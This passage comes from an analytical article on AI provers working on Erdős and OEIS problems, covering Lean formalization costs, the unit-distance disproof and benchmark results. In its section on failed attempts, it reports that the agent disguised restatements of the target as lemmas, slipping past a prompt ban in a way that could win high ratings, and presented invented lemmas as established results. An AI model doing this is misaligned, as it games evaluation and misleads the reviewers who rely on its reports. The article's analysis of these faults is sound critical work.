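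An answer may also be nearly in print without anyone noticing. Problem 846 is the clearest example. Problem 125 was also one repeated step away from a published proof, the 1970 paper on problem 12 contained the block idea, and the variant of problem 26 extends Ruzsa's old counterexample. AlphaProof had earlier solved problem 198, which asks whether the integers outside a Sidon set must contain an infinite sequence with equal spacing. It showed that they need not, using the numbers (n + 1)! + n, which begin 1, 3, 8, 27. Bloom notes in his entry on the problem that a simple counterexample was already implicit in a 1975 paper by Baumgartner. Aletheia, another Google DeepMind system, found complete answers in the literature to some supposedly open problems.

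Closeness to existing work could therefore explain at least four of the seven solved problems, including the two that specialists had worked on most. This explanation is hard to test on the failures, because mathematicians usually look for precedents after a proof appears, as Rödl did for problem 846. Nobody has searched the literature in the same way for all 344 unsolved problems, and some of their answers may be just as close to published work.

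Finally, a question may be obscure because it is minor. The variant of problem 138 is minor compared with the $500 question beside it. It is less clear whether problem 846 is. Its sister question mattered because a negative answer would have given a surprising new proof of Szemerédi's theorem, a central result about equally spaced integers, but the version about points on lines has no such consequence. Minor questions are too common to explain which problems the agent solved. When Bloom chose the most interesting and difficult of 652 open problems for his benchmark, he picked only 65, including 30, 39 and 41 from the sample above. He left out 14, 42, 44 and 155, and the agent had also failed on those.

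Attention and difficulty are also hard to separate. If an open problem has many papers, many attempts to solve it have already failed, while an untried problem may be easy or hard. A system that tries everything will find the easy ones among the untried problems, so its successes will look obscure even if obscurity doesn't help. Problem 30, by contrast, is well studied and still open. The best upper bound for the largest Sidon set is √N plus a constant times N^(1/4), and MathWorld records two further improvements in 2026, which lowered the constant from about 0.982 to 0.945. AlphaEvolve and Claude contributed to the latest one. The question asks for an error smaller than any positive power of N, so even a much smaller constant would not answer it.

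## The failed attempts: where the proofs broke down

Tsoukalas and colleagues devote a single paragraph to the 344 failures. They read the highest-rated sketches for a random sample of the unsolved problems. The agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, with `sorry` in place of a proof. For several problems, the best sketches relied on unproved lemmas that the agent described as established results. The team checked these lemmas by hand and found that the agent had invented them.

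The paper does not give the size of the sample or name the problems in it, and it describes how common each fault was only with the words "frequently" and "several." DeepMind released the finished proofs, but the paper mentions no release of the failed sketches, so outsiders cannot count the faults themselves. The sample size matters because a small sample could leave out many near misses. Suppose none of the sampled sketches was close to a proof. If the team read 20 of them, up to 14 percent of the failures, or about 48 problems, could still have been near misses. If they read 100, the figure would be about 3 percent, or ten problems.

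Reading only the top-rated sketches also gives a biased view of the failed attempts, because those sketches partly reflect what earns a high rating. A sketch with half of a real argument and four gaps may have ranked lower and gone unread.

### A lemma that restates the theorem

The following sketch is an invented example, not the agent's work. Its target is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

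```lean
/-- Key lemma: every n ≥ 2 lies midway between two primes
    (or is itself prime). -/
lemma symmetric_primes (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ k < n, (n - k).Prime ∧ (n + k).Prime := by
  sorry

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk, h1, h2⟩ := symmetric_primes n hn
  exact ⟨n - k, n + k, h1, h2, by omega⟩
```

The file still has one gap, the same one as the original, but it is now in a lemma that restates Goldbach's conjecture. If p + q = 2n and p is the smaller prime, then k = n − p gives the lemma's two primes, n − k and n + k. The only arithmetic Lean has verified is that these add up to 2n. A rater comparing this file with six messier ones might well put it first, because the theorem no longer contains a `sorry` and the lemma has a name and an explanation.

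DeepMind had tried to prevent this. The prover's prompt forbids using one `sorry` for a goal that takes several steps of reasoning, and the raters' prompt lists circular reasoning as a serious flaw. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the ban did not work but do not explain why. One likely reason is that a model that has found no approach to a proof has no separate steps to write down. A sketch must compile to enter the database, and a restated lemma is an easy way to meet that requirement.

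The raters were instructed not to judge a sketch bad just because AlphaProof failed to close its gaps. That is sensible when the gap is a hard technical step, but it may also have kept raters from penalizing sketches whose gap was a disguised copy of the conjecture. The cache of settled subgoals doesn't catch the repetition either, because it matches subgoals by their exact Lean form, so a reworded conjecture goes to AlphaProof as a new subgoal.

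A sketch that only restates the target does not look like a proof in progress, but the search may still have been close to a proof. The successful search on problem 125 went through the same stage. The subgoal that the language model had to break up there was that A + B has lower density zero, which was the entire answer. Tsoukalas and colleagues do not report how often sketches for the nine solved statements had this fault shortly before they succeeded, so it is unclear whether the failed searches that had it were far from a proof or merely stopped too soon.

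### Theorems that do not exist, and theorems missing from Lean

An invented theorem can easily go unnoticed in a proof written in English, since a reader who doesn't know the literature may trust the citation. In Lean it leaves a `sorry`, so it cannot produce a false success. Tsoukalas and colleagues see this as an argument for checking proofs formally from beginning to end. Invented theorems can still waste search time, because the raters accept gaps that are standard mathematics, and a gap labelled as a known theorem looks more standard than most.

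A real theorem can leave the same gap if it hasn't been formalized. Szemerédi's theorem states that every set of integers with positive upper density contains equally spaced sequences of any finite length. Endre Szemerédi proved it in 1975, but according to Lean's entry *Szemerédi's theorem* in a list of formalization targets, nobody had formalized it in any major proof assistant as of 2026. Mathlib has only the case of three equally spaced terms. An agent that found a sound argument based on the full theorem would have to formalize the theorem too, or leave it as a `sorry`. Lean would not distinguish that sketch, which would be a proof by ordinary standards, from one that used a `sorry` for an invented result and might be worthless. Tsoukalas and colleagues do not say whether any failed sketch relied on a real but unformalized theorem.

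### What the 344 contained

Since DeepMind did not select the problems, the 344 failures include some famous conjectures. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 242*, the documentation for one of the Lean files, shows that the Erdős–Straus conjecture was in the repository by September 2025. The conjecture is that for every n > 2 the fraction 4/n is a sum of three different unit fractions, as in 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/10. The file also contains a generalization by Andrzej Schinzel, which replaces 4 with any fixed numerator and requires a solution only for large n. Problem 242 therefore probably accounts for two of the 344.

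It also shows how a sketch can contain many verified steps and still be nowhere near a proof. Four formulas cover most values of n:

- n = 2m: 4/n = 1/m + 1/(m+1) + 1/(m(m+1))
- n = 3m: 4/n = 1/m + 1/(4m) + 1/(12m)
- n = 3m − 1: 4/n = 1/m + 1/n + 1/(mn)
- n = 4m − 1: 4/n = 1/m + 1/(mn+1) + 1/(mn(mn+1))

Together they settle every n except those that leave remainder 1 when divided by 12, such as 13, 25 and 37. A sketch could prove eleven of the twelve cases in Lean and put the twelfth under a single `sorry`. Unlike the Goldbach sketch, it would have made a real reduction, but all the difficulty is in the remaining case. MathWorld's *Erdős-Straus Conjecture*, which cites Bloom's entry as of October 2026, gives a bound of N·exp(−c(ln N)^(3/4)) on the number of exceptions up to N, for some constant c > 0. Any exceptions are therefore very rare, but the bound does not rule them out.

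The run also certainly included the prize questions in problems 30, 39, 41 and 138, which all had Lean statements shortly before the run and were still open in August.

Two other famous conjectures are less certain to have been on the list in February 2026, but they probably were, since Firsching and colleagues acknowledge that the repository favours well-known problems. One is the sunflower conjecture, problem 20. A sunflower is a collection of sets in which every two have the same elements in common, like {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. The conjecture is that for every k there is a constant c such that any collection of more than cⁿ sets of size n contains a sunflower of k sets.

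The other is problem 3, which asks whether a set of positive integers whose reciprocals have an infinite sum must contain equally spaced sequences of every finite length. Quanta Magazine's *Landmark Math Proof Clears Hurdle in Top Erdős Conjecture* (2020) reports that two mathematicians, one of them Bloom, proved the three-term case that year.

Problem 3 would be hard to prove in Lean even for someone who already knew a proof. A positive answer would imply Szemerédi's theorem, because the reciprocals of any set with positive upper density have an infinite sum. The reciprocals of the primes do too, so it would also imply the Green–Tao theorem, that the primes contain equally spaced sequences of every length. Lean's *Green–Tao theorem* lists that theorem as unformalized too. A Lean proof of problem 3 would therefore be the first formal proof of both theorems.

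Famous conjectures cannot account for most of the failures, however. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures for their difficulty and interest, and 50 of the Lean statements came from Formal Conjectures, according to Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark. They made the selection in September, after the repository had grown, so at most about 50 of the 344 failures, or roughly one in seven, were on these conjectures. This count leaves out a few other famous problems that had been solved by then and were no longer eligible.

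### No idea, no formal proof, or no proof to find

A search can fail because the agent never found the idea for a proof, or because it had the idea but could not write it in Lean. The statement may also have no Lean proof, because it is faulty or because the axioms do not decide it.

An agent can fail to translate a proof into Lean even when the proof is already known. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that converts written proofs into Lean and tests it on two papers about Erdős problems. Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours. LeanMarathon formalized all seven target theorems, but needed 8,513 lines for the paper on problem 1051 and 14,592 for the results on problems 164 and 1217. Even with a detailed log, it may be unclear which difficulty stopped an agent, as with the Lean timeouts that Moalla and colleagues report for problem 125.

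AlphaProof Nexus also failed on statements with known proofs. Firsching and colleagues gave a development version 100 statements that were not open, half research results and half simpler facts, at up to $100 each. It proved 66. A later audit found that four of the 100 could not be proved as written, and that seven others differed from the intended statements but were at least as hard. Even if all eleven were among the 34 failures, the agent missed 23 statements with known proofs. These failures could be due to a missing idea or trouble with Lean, but not to the absence of a proof.

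Some faulty statements cannot be settled. Problem 274 is whether a group can be divided into two or more cosets (shifted copies of subgroups) of different sizes. An early Lean version, which Firsching and colleagues reproduce, mistakenly required subgroups that together generate the group. It also required one answer, true or false, that held for every group. The answer is true for the integers modulo 6, because the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} have different sizes and together generate the group. It is false for the integers modulo 2, which have no suitable subgroups. Neither answer could therefore be proved for every group, and any search would have run to its limit.

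Even a correctly translated conjecture can be false. The 2025 file for problem 242 states the Erdős–Straus conjecture as true, with no blank for answering true or false. If the conjecture is false, an agent working from that file could not have proved it.

If the audit's four percent rate held for the 344 statements, about 14 of them could not be proved as written. This is only a rough estimate, because the audited statements were not open problems and the maintainers regularly look for false statements by trying to disprove them.

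Undecidable statements are even harder to recognise. Some questions about infinite sets are independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. The continuum hypothesis is one example, and Lean's slightly stronger axioms don't settle it either. The risk of undecidability is greatest for problems like 918, which concerns graphs with ℵ₂ vertices, the third-smallest infinite size, and is small for most questions about finite sets and whole numbers. Firsching and colleagues plan to let visitors to the repository's website vote on whether a conjecture is true, false or independent of ZFC, but votes would not prove independence.

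The two patterns in DeepMind's sample do not distinguish these cases. An agent will restate the target both when it lacks an idea and when no proof exists. A sketch that relied on a real but unformalized theorem would be good evidence that the agent had found the idea, but the paper reports no such sketch.

Later proofs give better evidence of what the agent missed. In a run with a modest budget, AlphaProof Nexus solved none of 100 open statements drawn at random from the whole repository. By November, the maintainers had reclassified 17 of them as solved. Thirteen had formal proofs, one followed from another new result, and three had already been settled in the literature. The agent therefore missed a possible Lean proof for at least 13 of the 100. The same share of the 344 unsolved Erdős statements would be about 45, although the sample also included problems from other sources. The new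 proofs do not show whether the agent had come close to proving any of the statements it missed.

### What an unfinished sketch is worth

Tsoukalas and colleagues reply that a failed attempt can still be useful. The mathematicians they worked with said that the agents' attempts improved their understanding of a problem even without a proof. Because Lean had checked everything outside the gaps, they could concentrate on the gaps. Zhang reports the same view, but also reports that some mathematicians worry that heavy use of AI could weaken people's motivation to explore problems and understand proofs.

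The main example is the graph reconstruction conjecture, which is not one of the 353 statements. A graph is a set of points with some pairs joined by lines. Deleting one point and its lines gives a card, and the graph's deck has one card for each point. The conjecture is that the deck determines any graph with at least three points, up to the names of its points. For example, a triangle gives three cards, each showing two joined points, while a path of three points gives two such cards and one with two separate points. The claim fails for graphs with two points because both possible graphs give two cards with a single point each.

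Experiments with AlphaEvolve led the team to two variants for bipartite graphs, whose points fall into two groups with lines only between the groups. The experiments also led to a proposed algorithm for rebuilding a graph from its deck. AlphaProof Nexus proved one variant completely. It did not prove that the algorithm always works, but its sketches clarified the structure of the problem and led to simpler versions of the conjectures.

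This evidence comes from the project's own collaborators and includes no comparison with mathematicians who worked unaided. Sketches are also more useful when experts are following the work. In the graph project, a simpler equivalent form of the conjecture counted as help because someone was there to use it, whereas in the Erdős run, a lemma equivalent to the target was no help unless the agent itself found a way to continue.

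Problem 57 on Ben Green's list of open questions shows how much human input can matter. The problem is to determine whether two spaces of functions on a finite commutative group coincide. The agent settled the version for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones, and the agent got stuck on that version. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample on the group with three elements. The team wrote a new Lean statement claiming that the counterexample works, and the agent proved it.

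## Problem 90: a proof that is short on paper and enormous in Lean

An agent that needs a theorem missing from Mathlib has to prove that theorem first, and problem 90 gives an idea of how much work this can take. The problem is the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946. On 20 May 2026, one day before Tsoukalas and colleagues submitted their paper, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture in ordinary mathematical prose. A complete Lean version of the 18-page argument takes 1.2 million lines.

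### Counting pairs at distance one

The question is how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points in a row with spacing 1 give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives almost 2n, since most points have four neighbours at distance 1.

Erdős got more pairs of points at distance 1 by shrinking the grid. If it shrinks until points that were √5 apart are 1 apart, most points have eight neighbours at distance 1, because the steps of length √5 in the original grid are (±1, ±2) and (±2, ±1). Using √65 instead gives 16 neighbours, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and √1105 gives 32. Each new prime factor that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number (65 is 5 · 13, and 1105 is 5 · 13 · 17).

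Each doubling needs more points than the last, because the grid has to be wider than the step, and the step grows with the product of the primes. For large n the method gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c. The gain over n tends to infinity, but more slowly than n^0.001 or any other fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that he offered $500 for a disproof. The best known upper bound, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

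The OpenAI model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, for a fixed ε > 0 and arbitrarily large n. Nine mathematicians, including Bloom, verified and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Their version gives an ε of only about 6 × 10^(−38). Will Sawin, another of the nine, soon raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). With that exponent, the number of pairs per point grows by about one percent each time n doubles.

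### From the grid to larger number systems

The grid consists of the Gaussian integers, the complex numbers a + bi where a and b are integers. A step of length 1 is a complex number of absolute value 1. The prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives one such step, (3 + 4i)/5. A prime has at most one such pair of factors in the Gaussian integers, so more steps require more primes and a larger grid.

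OpenAI's model enlarged the number system instead. In a suitable larger system, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors, where f can be arbitrarily large. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations without adding a new prime to the denominators. The model used several primes, while Alon and colleagues use high powers of the factors. Either method replaces the 2 with a larger number.

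Most combinations do not correspond to actual numbers, because factorization in these systems works only with ideals, which are sets of numbers that act as factors. Ideals fall into finitely many classes, and any two combinations in the same class yield a number of absolute value 1. If there are H classes, the largest contains at least 1/H of the combinations. The construction therefore works as long as H grows more slowly than the number of combinations.

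The last step turns these numbers into points in the plane. Each number in the system has f complex coordinates, one for each way of placing the system inside the complex numbers (counting mirror images once). The model's proof uses systems in which a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. The points are the first coordinates of all numbers that have the permitted denominators and whose coordinates are all at most R in absolute value. Adding one of the special numbers moves every coordinate by exactly 1, so a number whose coordinates are within R − 1 stays within R. The number of points, n, is at most exponential in f, while the number of neighbours per point is at least exponential in f, so each point has at least a fixed power of n neighbours on average.

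This requires systems with arbitrarily large f in which H grows at most exponentially. Work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in 1964 made it possible to construct them as an infinite tower of number systems, each contained in the next. The symmetries of the tower form a group, and if the group is infinite, the tower never ends. By the Golod–Shafarevich inequality, a finite group of the relevant type with d generators needs more than d²/4 relations. In the example Alon and colleagues give, the group has five generators and, by an earlier theorem of Shafarevich, at most six relations. A finite group with five generators would need at least seven, so this one is infinite.

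Mathematicians had used such towers before, for instance to build error-correcting codes, but most experts believed Erdős was right, so they had little reason to try them here. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, argued in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI systems can pursue unpromising routes for longer than people can, without getting overwhelmed.

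### Two missing theorems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives both lengths and attributes the 1.2 million lines mainly to a deep result that the 18-page paper could cite but Mathlib did not contain. Eight days after OpenAI's announcement, the company Logical Intelligence had released a Lean version with 33,087 lines, according to its *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026). But that version assumes two textbook theorems without proof, the Golod–Shafarevich inequality and Shafarevich's limit on the number of relations. The company's agent had started with about 30 assumed theorems and reduced them to these two.

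The second is harder to supply because it depends on class field theory, a body of early twentieth-century number theory whose proofs still take more than a hundred pages.

The version with the two assumptions has less than 3 percent as many lines as the complete one. Some of the difference may be padding, since different systems wrote the two versions and machine-written Lean can be much longer than necessary. Math, Inc. (2026), which develops the formalization agent Gauss, reports that automatic clean-up cut its sphere-packing proof from 500,000 lines to about 200,000. If the proof for problem 90 shrank in the same proportion, it would still have 480,000 lines.

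Assuming a theorem also brings back a risk that Lean otherwise removes, because people have to check that the assumption matches the textbook theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, found errors in the first versions of the assumed theorems, and the agent had to correct them. AlphaProof Nexus could not have assumed these theorems, because SafeVerify rejects any proof with an extra axiom.

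The conjecture is easy to state in Lean. Kim Morrison states its negation in a few lines in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, an entry in a public benchmark of Lean problems. The entry was still marked unsolved in mid-June. *Erdos90*, a repository by the GitHub user plby, now contains a complete proof.

### A cheaper disproof

The work of formalizing also depends on the choice of proof. The mathematician Levent Alpöge wrote a one-page disproof that proves a weaker bound. It shows that for every constant C, some large sets of n points have more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance 1. This refutes the conjecture as Erdős stated it in 1946, but it doesn't give a lower bound of n^(1+ε) for a fixed ε > 0.

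Alpöge constructs explicit number systems by adding i and the square roots of 3, 7, 11 and further primes of the same kind to the rational numbers, so the proof needs neither an infinite tower nor either of the two missing theorems. According to *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, the documentation of the Lean version, three AI systems formalized the proof in one working day, 11 June 2026. They still needed results from outside Mathlib, including a form of the prime number theorem that another Lean project had already proved.

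So a Lean agent could in principle have disproved Erdős's original conjecture without writing a million lines. But Alpöge was simplifying OpenAI's construction, which an agent working in February would not have had. It would have had to find both the idea and a simpler version of it.

### How a problem got into the run

Someone first has to write the problem in Lean. The problems in Formal Conjectures come from Bloom's catalogue, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), Wikipedia, research papers and several other lists. Contributors choose what to add. Each entry has a Lean statement, an English statement, and labels for its subject and status, and a reviewer who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to approve each entry. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most now use AI tools.

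The repository covers fields of mathematics unevenly. In the autumn of 2026 it had 7,559 statements, including solved problems and simple tests of definitions. Of these, 4,689 were labelled number theory and 2,372 combinatorics, with some labelled both. Convex and discrete geometry, the field of problem 90, came third with 371, and algebraic geometry had 180. Firsching and colleagues acknowledge that Mathlib's coverage limits what contributors can state, and that contributors favour famous conjectures and Erdős problems.

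For Erdős problems, the first limit seems weak. Mathlib had no definition of natural density, for example, so the maintainers wrote one. It is part of a collection of 251 files that fill such gaps. By the autumn the repository contained statements of 827 open problems from Bloom's catalogue, more than twice the 353 of February, even though problems solved in the meantime no longer counted. Of the 65 open problems that Adamczewski and Bloom chose for their benchmark, 17 had no statement in the repository, but an AI system could write all 17. Most of the problems absent in February were probably missing because no volunteer had written their statements yet, not because the library was inadequate.

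Under an editorial rule, contributors try to include the simplest open variant of each conjecture as well as more general forms. This may have raised the solve rate, because an agent that attempts every statement gets some easier targets alongside the main question, as happened with problem 138.

### Was problem 90 among the 353?

Problem 90 was probably among the 353 problems, but the evidence is indirect. Tsoukalas and colleagues name the nine solved problems and do not list the others in their main text. Problem 90 was open in February 2026, its Lean statement is short, and it is one of the best-known questions in its field. About three in four of the problems that Adamczewski and Bloom selected had a statement in Formal Conjectures by September. The share would have been lower in February, when the repository was smaller.

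If problem 90 was on the list, it is one of the 344 that the agent tried and failed to solve. Otherwise, DeepMind's run provides no evidence about it.

### What the nine proofs needed

All 353 problems already had Lean statements, so the only part of formalization that could explain why the agent solved nine and not the other 344 is the difficulty of writing the proofs in Lean. The table lists the main tools used in the nine proofs and where the agent could find them, though it may have proved some of them again itself.

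| Statement | Main tools | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| 12(i), 12(ii) | Chinese Remainder Theorem; large sets without three equally spaced elements | Mathlib, which includes Behrend's construction |
| 26 (variant) | Chinese Remainder Theorem; infinitely many primes; divergence of the harmonic series | Mathlib |
| 125 | Digits in a given base; Dirichlet's approximation theorem | Mathlib |
| 138 (variant) | Existence of the van der Waerden numbers | Follows from the Hales–Jewett theorem in Mathlib |
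| 152 | Counting in finite sets | Mathlib |
| 741(i) | Upper density | Extra files in Formal Conjectures |
| 741(ii) | Explicit intervals of integers | Basic arithmetic in Mathlib |
| 846 | Ramsey's theorem for triangles | Short enough to prove from scratch |

None of the nine solved problems needed a theorem whose proof would have been a project of its own. This fits two explanations equally well. Missing theory may have stopped the agent on other problems, or the agent may have been able to find only simple arguments, which mostly use standard tools.

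### Lean proofs of other research results

Problem 90 is an extreme case, and other formalizations of recent work on Erdős problems are far shorter. In *Erdős Problem 848*, vibecodermcswaggins (2026), a user of the Lean community's chat forum, reported a complete proof of that problem in about 3,900 lines. *LeanMarathon*, which describes a system that turns written papers into Lean, gives separate figures for three runs, with the cost at GPT-5.5's public prices.

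| Result | Lean lines | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 848 | about 3,900 | – |
| Problem 1196 | 3,988 | $189 |
| Problem 1051 and its generalizations | 8,513 | $257 |
| Problems 164 and 1217 | 14,592, including the proof for 1196 | $624 for the new part |
| Problem 90, assuming two theorems | 33,087 | – |
| Problem 90, complete | 1.2 million | – |

Problem 1196 concerns sets of integers in which no element divides another. Math, Inc.'s agent had formalized the same result in roughly 4,000 lines, almost exactly the length of LeanMarathon's version. Two systems can write formalizations of similar length when Mathlib covers most of what a proof needs.

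Even there, small gaps in Mathlib slowed the work. The argument for problem 164 uses the fact that the Dirichlet eta function always increases. Mathlib had no such lemma, and the first attempt to prove it led to a false inequality. The system then had to go back to the paper and formalize its less direct argument from probability theory.

LeanMarathon cost three to six cents per line, counting only the new lines in the last run. At that rate, $300 pays for roughly 5,000 to 10,000 lines, and 1.2 million lines would cost between $36,000 and $71,000. These figures are rough and come from a different system that started with a written proof, but they suggest that DeepMind's budget of a few hundred dollars per problem could cover formalizing a paper like the one on problem 1196, but not the OpenAI disproof.

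The agent's limit of 270,000 edits per problem also suggests that it could not have written a proof this long. To produce 1.2 million lines, its ten provers would have had to add more than four lines to the final proof with every edit, with no failed attempts or duplicated work.

### How many failures this could explain

Formalization alone would therefore have stopped AlphaProof Nexus from completing a proof like OpenAI's. But if the agent attempted problem 90, it may have failed for another reason. An unreleased OpenAI model found the argument, and Gemini 3.1 Pro might not have found it even in prose.

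The same doubt applies to the other failures. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that Lean benchmarks may substantially underestimate mathematical ability, because a model can have a correct argument and run out of budget while rebuilding standard results that Mathlib lacks. Formal proofs also lag behind written ones in the repository. Of the 2,923 research-level statements that mathematicians consider settled, only 1,234, or 42 percent, have a recorded Lean proof, though no one may have tried to formalize many of the rest.

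No reported sketch lacked only an unformalized theorem, but gaps in Mathlib may still have prevented some solutions. A language model that has learned what Mathlib contains may never try an argument that relies on a missing theorem, so no sketch would show the gap's effect. Researchers could test the effect of formalization directly by giving the same model the same problems twice, once in Lean and once in prose, with experts grading the prose answers. The problems it solved only in prose would be the ones that formalization had kept it from solving.

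## Two other runs that reported their failures: OEIS conjectures and Aletheia

Reports of AI solving an open problem rarely mention how many other problems the same system failed to solve. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) complains that people announce successes but not failures. They also often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing cost and how much of the answer was already in print. Epoch AI makes the same complaint about Erdős problems. The most impressive results came from AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments that produced them.

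A list of solved problems gives no success rate without the number of attempts. Tao's wiki of AI work on Erdős problems has this limit, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, calls the wiki an observational register. The number of successes is also uncertain, because Bloom's site has dozens of AI-generated proofs and, according to Tao, no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for many of them.

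Tao's essay gives no success rate for Erdős problems, though he had earlier estimated one to two percent. He instead cites a rate from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but not published. In its second batch, at least one of four AI systems gave an acceptable answer to seven of the ten problems. Each system may have solved fewer than seven, and all ten problems had known solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom address the complaint for open problems by using a fixed list of 68 problems and a fixed budget.

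Google DeepMind has published the number of attempts for two more large runs on open problems. One used the AlphaProof Nexus agent on conjectures about integer sequences. The other used Aletheia, a system that writes its proofs in prose, on Erdős problems.

### How Gemini chose the sequence conjectures

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a database of sequences such as the primes and the Fibonacci numbers. Many entries include conjectures, often patterns that a contributor noticed in the computed terms. Tsoukalas and colleagues collected 2,649 open conjectures and asked Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting and nontrivial but not famous, and that looked like good candidates for automated proof. Another Gemini-based agent translated the 500 into Lean. A Lean update made eight unusable, and the full-featured agent proved 44 of the remaining 492 (8.9 percent).

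The filter probably raised the success rate by removing famous and unpromising conjectures, which are hard to prove, though it also removed trivial ones, which are easy. If the agent had also tried the 2,149 rejected conjectures and proved none, its success rate on the whole collection would have been 1.7 percent.

An AI system had written the Lean statements, so the team guarded against misformalization by requiring the agent to prove "test lemmas" before attempting a conjecture. These lemmas state that the Lean definition produces the first few terms of the sequence. A definition that starts counting at the wrong place would usually fail this test. But the lemmas check only the definition, so they would miss a wrong inequality sign in the conjecture. People therefore reviewed the results and counted the 44 as correctly formalized and previously unproved.

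### Subsets with a whole-number average

One of the 44 concerns sequence A051293, which counts the nonempty subsets of {1, 2, …, n} whose average is a whole number. For n = 3 there are five: {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. For n = 4 there are eight. The conjecture gives a precise estimate for large n:

a(n) = (2^(n+1) / n) · (1 + 1/n + 3/n² + 13/n³ + 75/n⁴ + 541/n⁵ + smaller terms)

A set of k numbers has a whole-number average exactly when k divides its sum, which should happen for about one in k such sets. Most subsets have about n/2 elements, so about 2/n of all 2^n subsets should qualify, which explains the factor in front.

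To turn this into a proof, the agent had to show that the sums really are spread almost evenly over the possible remainders. It used roots of unity, complex numbers evenly spaced around a circle. With their help, the number of qualifying sets of size k becomes C(n, k)/k, where C(n, k) is the number of all sets of size k, plus error terms. The error terms come from products of the form

(1 + zω)(1 + zω²) ⋯ (1 + zωⁿ),

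where ω is a root of unity other than 1 and z is any point on the circle. Each factor has absolute value at most 2, which alone would allow the product to reach 2^n. But the powers of ω repeat after some number L of steps, and L consecutive factors multiply to 1 − (−z)^L, which is at most 2 in absolute value. Since L is at least 2 and at most n, the whole product is at most 2 · 2^(n/2). Over all k, the errors add up to at most 2n · 2^(n/2). For n = 100 that is about 2.3 × 10^17, in a total of about 2.6 × 10^28.

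The main terms C(n, k)/k add up to

(2 − 1)/1 + (2² − 1)/2 + (2³ − 1)/3 + … + (2ⁿ − 1)/n.

The last few terms make up most of this sum, and expanding them in powers of 1/n gives the coefficients in the conjecture. The 13, for example, is half of 1³/2 + 2³/4 + 3³/8 + …, which equals 26. These coefficients were already in the conjecture, so the agent only had to check that the formula grows by almost exactly 2^n/n from n − 1 to n, and that the discrepancies stay small when added up.

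The second OEIS proof in the paper's supplement is also elementary. The conjecture is that the eighth root of a certain series has whole-number coefficients. The series is built from the determinants of square grids filled with the numbers 1, 5, 73, 1,445 and so on. These numbers leave remainders 1, 2, 1, 2, … on division by 3 and always 1 on division by 4. Adding the first row to the others or subtracting it can therefore make all the other rows divisible by 3, and subtracting it makes them divisible by 4. Large powers of 3 and 4 therefore divide the determinant. The 2 × 2 determinant, for instance, is 1 · 73 − 5 · 5 = 48, which is divisible by both. The conjecture then follows with a little algebra.

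Tsoukalas and colleagues say that the two conjectures had probably not received much attention. They also suggest that much of the work on the first was finding the formula, so the proof mainly confirmed an expert's intuition.

### Later models on the same conjectures

DeepMind released the 492 Lean statements, and *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) turned them into a benchmark for general-purpose language models. Its agent is a simple loop with a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports the remaining budget. A model succeeds if it proves the conjecture or its negation in Lean. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $50 on the full set or $200 on a random subset of 100.

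| System | All 492, up to $50 each | Random 100, up to $200 each |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus (DeepMind's own run and budget) | 9% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 44% |

By August 2026 a simple agent had settled 147 of the conjectures, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus. Adamczewski takes this as a sign that good models need little added structure. His more elaborate agent did no better than the simple one, and neither did agents with access to 476,000 mathematics papers. But Claude Opus 4.8 came out three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Adamczewski's agents could also run Python and a computer algebra system, which helps when a conjecture about integers might have a counterexample. DeepMind's agent could only edit its Lean file and call AlphaProof.

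The 30 percent also had less human checking than the 9 percent. People had reviewed all 44 of the statements DeepMind proved, although its public repository contains only 38 of the proofs. Adamczewski used the statements without further review and expects that some are wrong, which would probably make them easier to settle. When he rechecked the Claude Opus 4.8 proofs with a second verification program, the program rejected the proofs of five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect and accepted two proofs that the first program had lacked the resources to finish checking, so the score fell from 147 to 144.

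The success rate rose by only about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear sign of levelling off at $200. Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each conjecture it settled. If all 345 failures used their full $50, the run cost about $18,700 in total, or $127 per settled conjecture. As in DeepMind's Erdős run, the cost per success is much higher when the failures are included.

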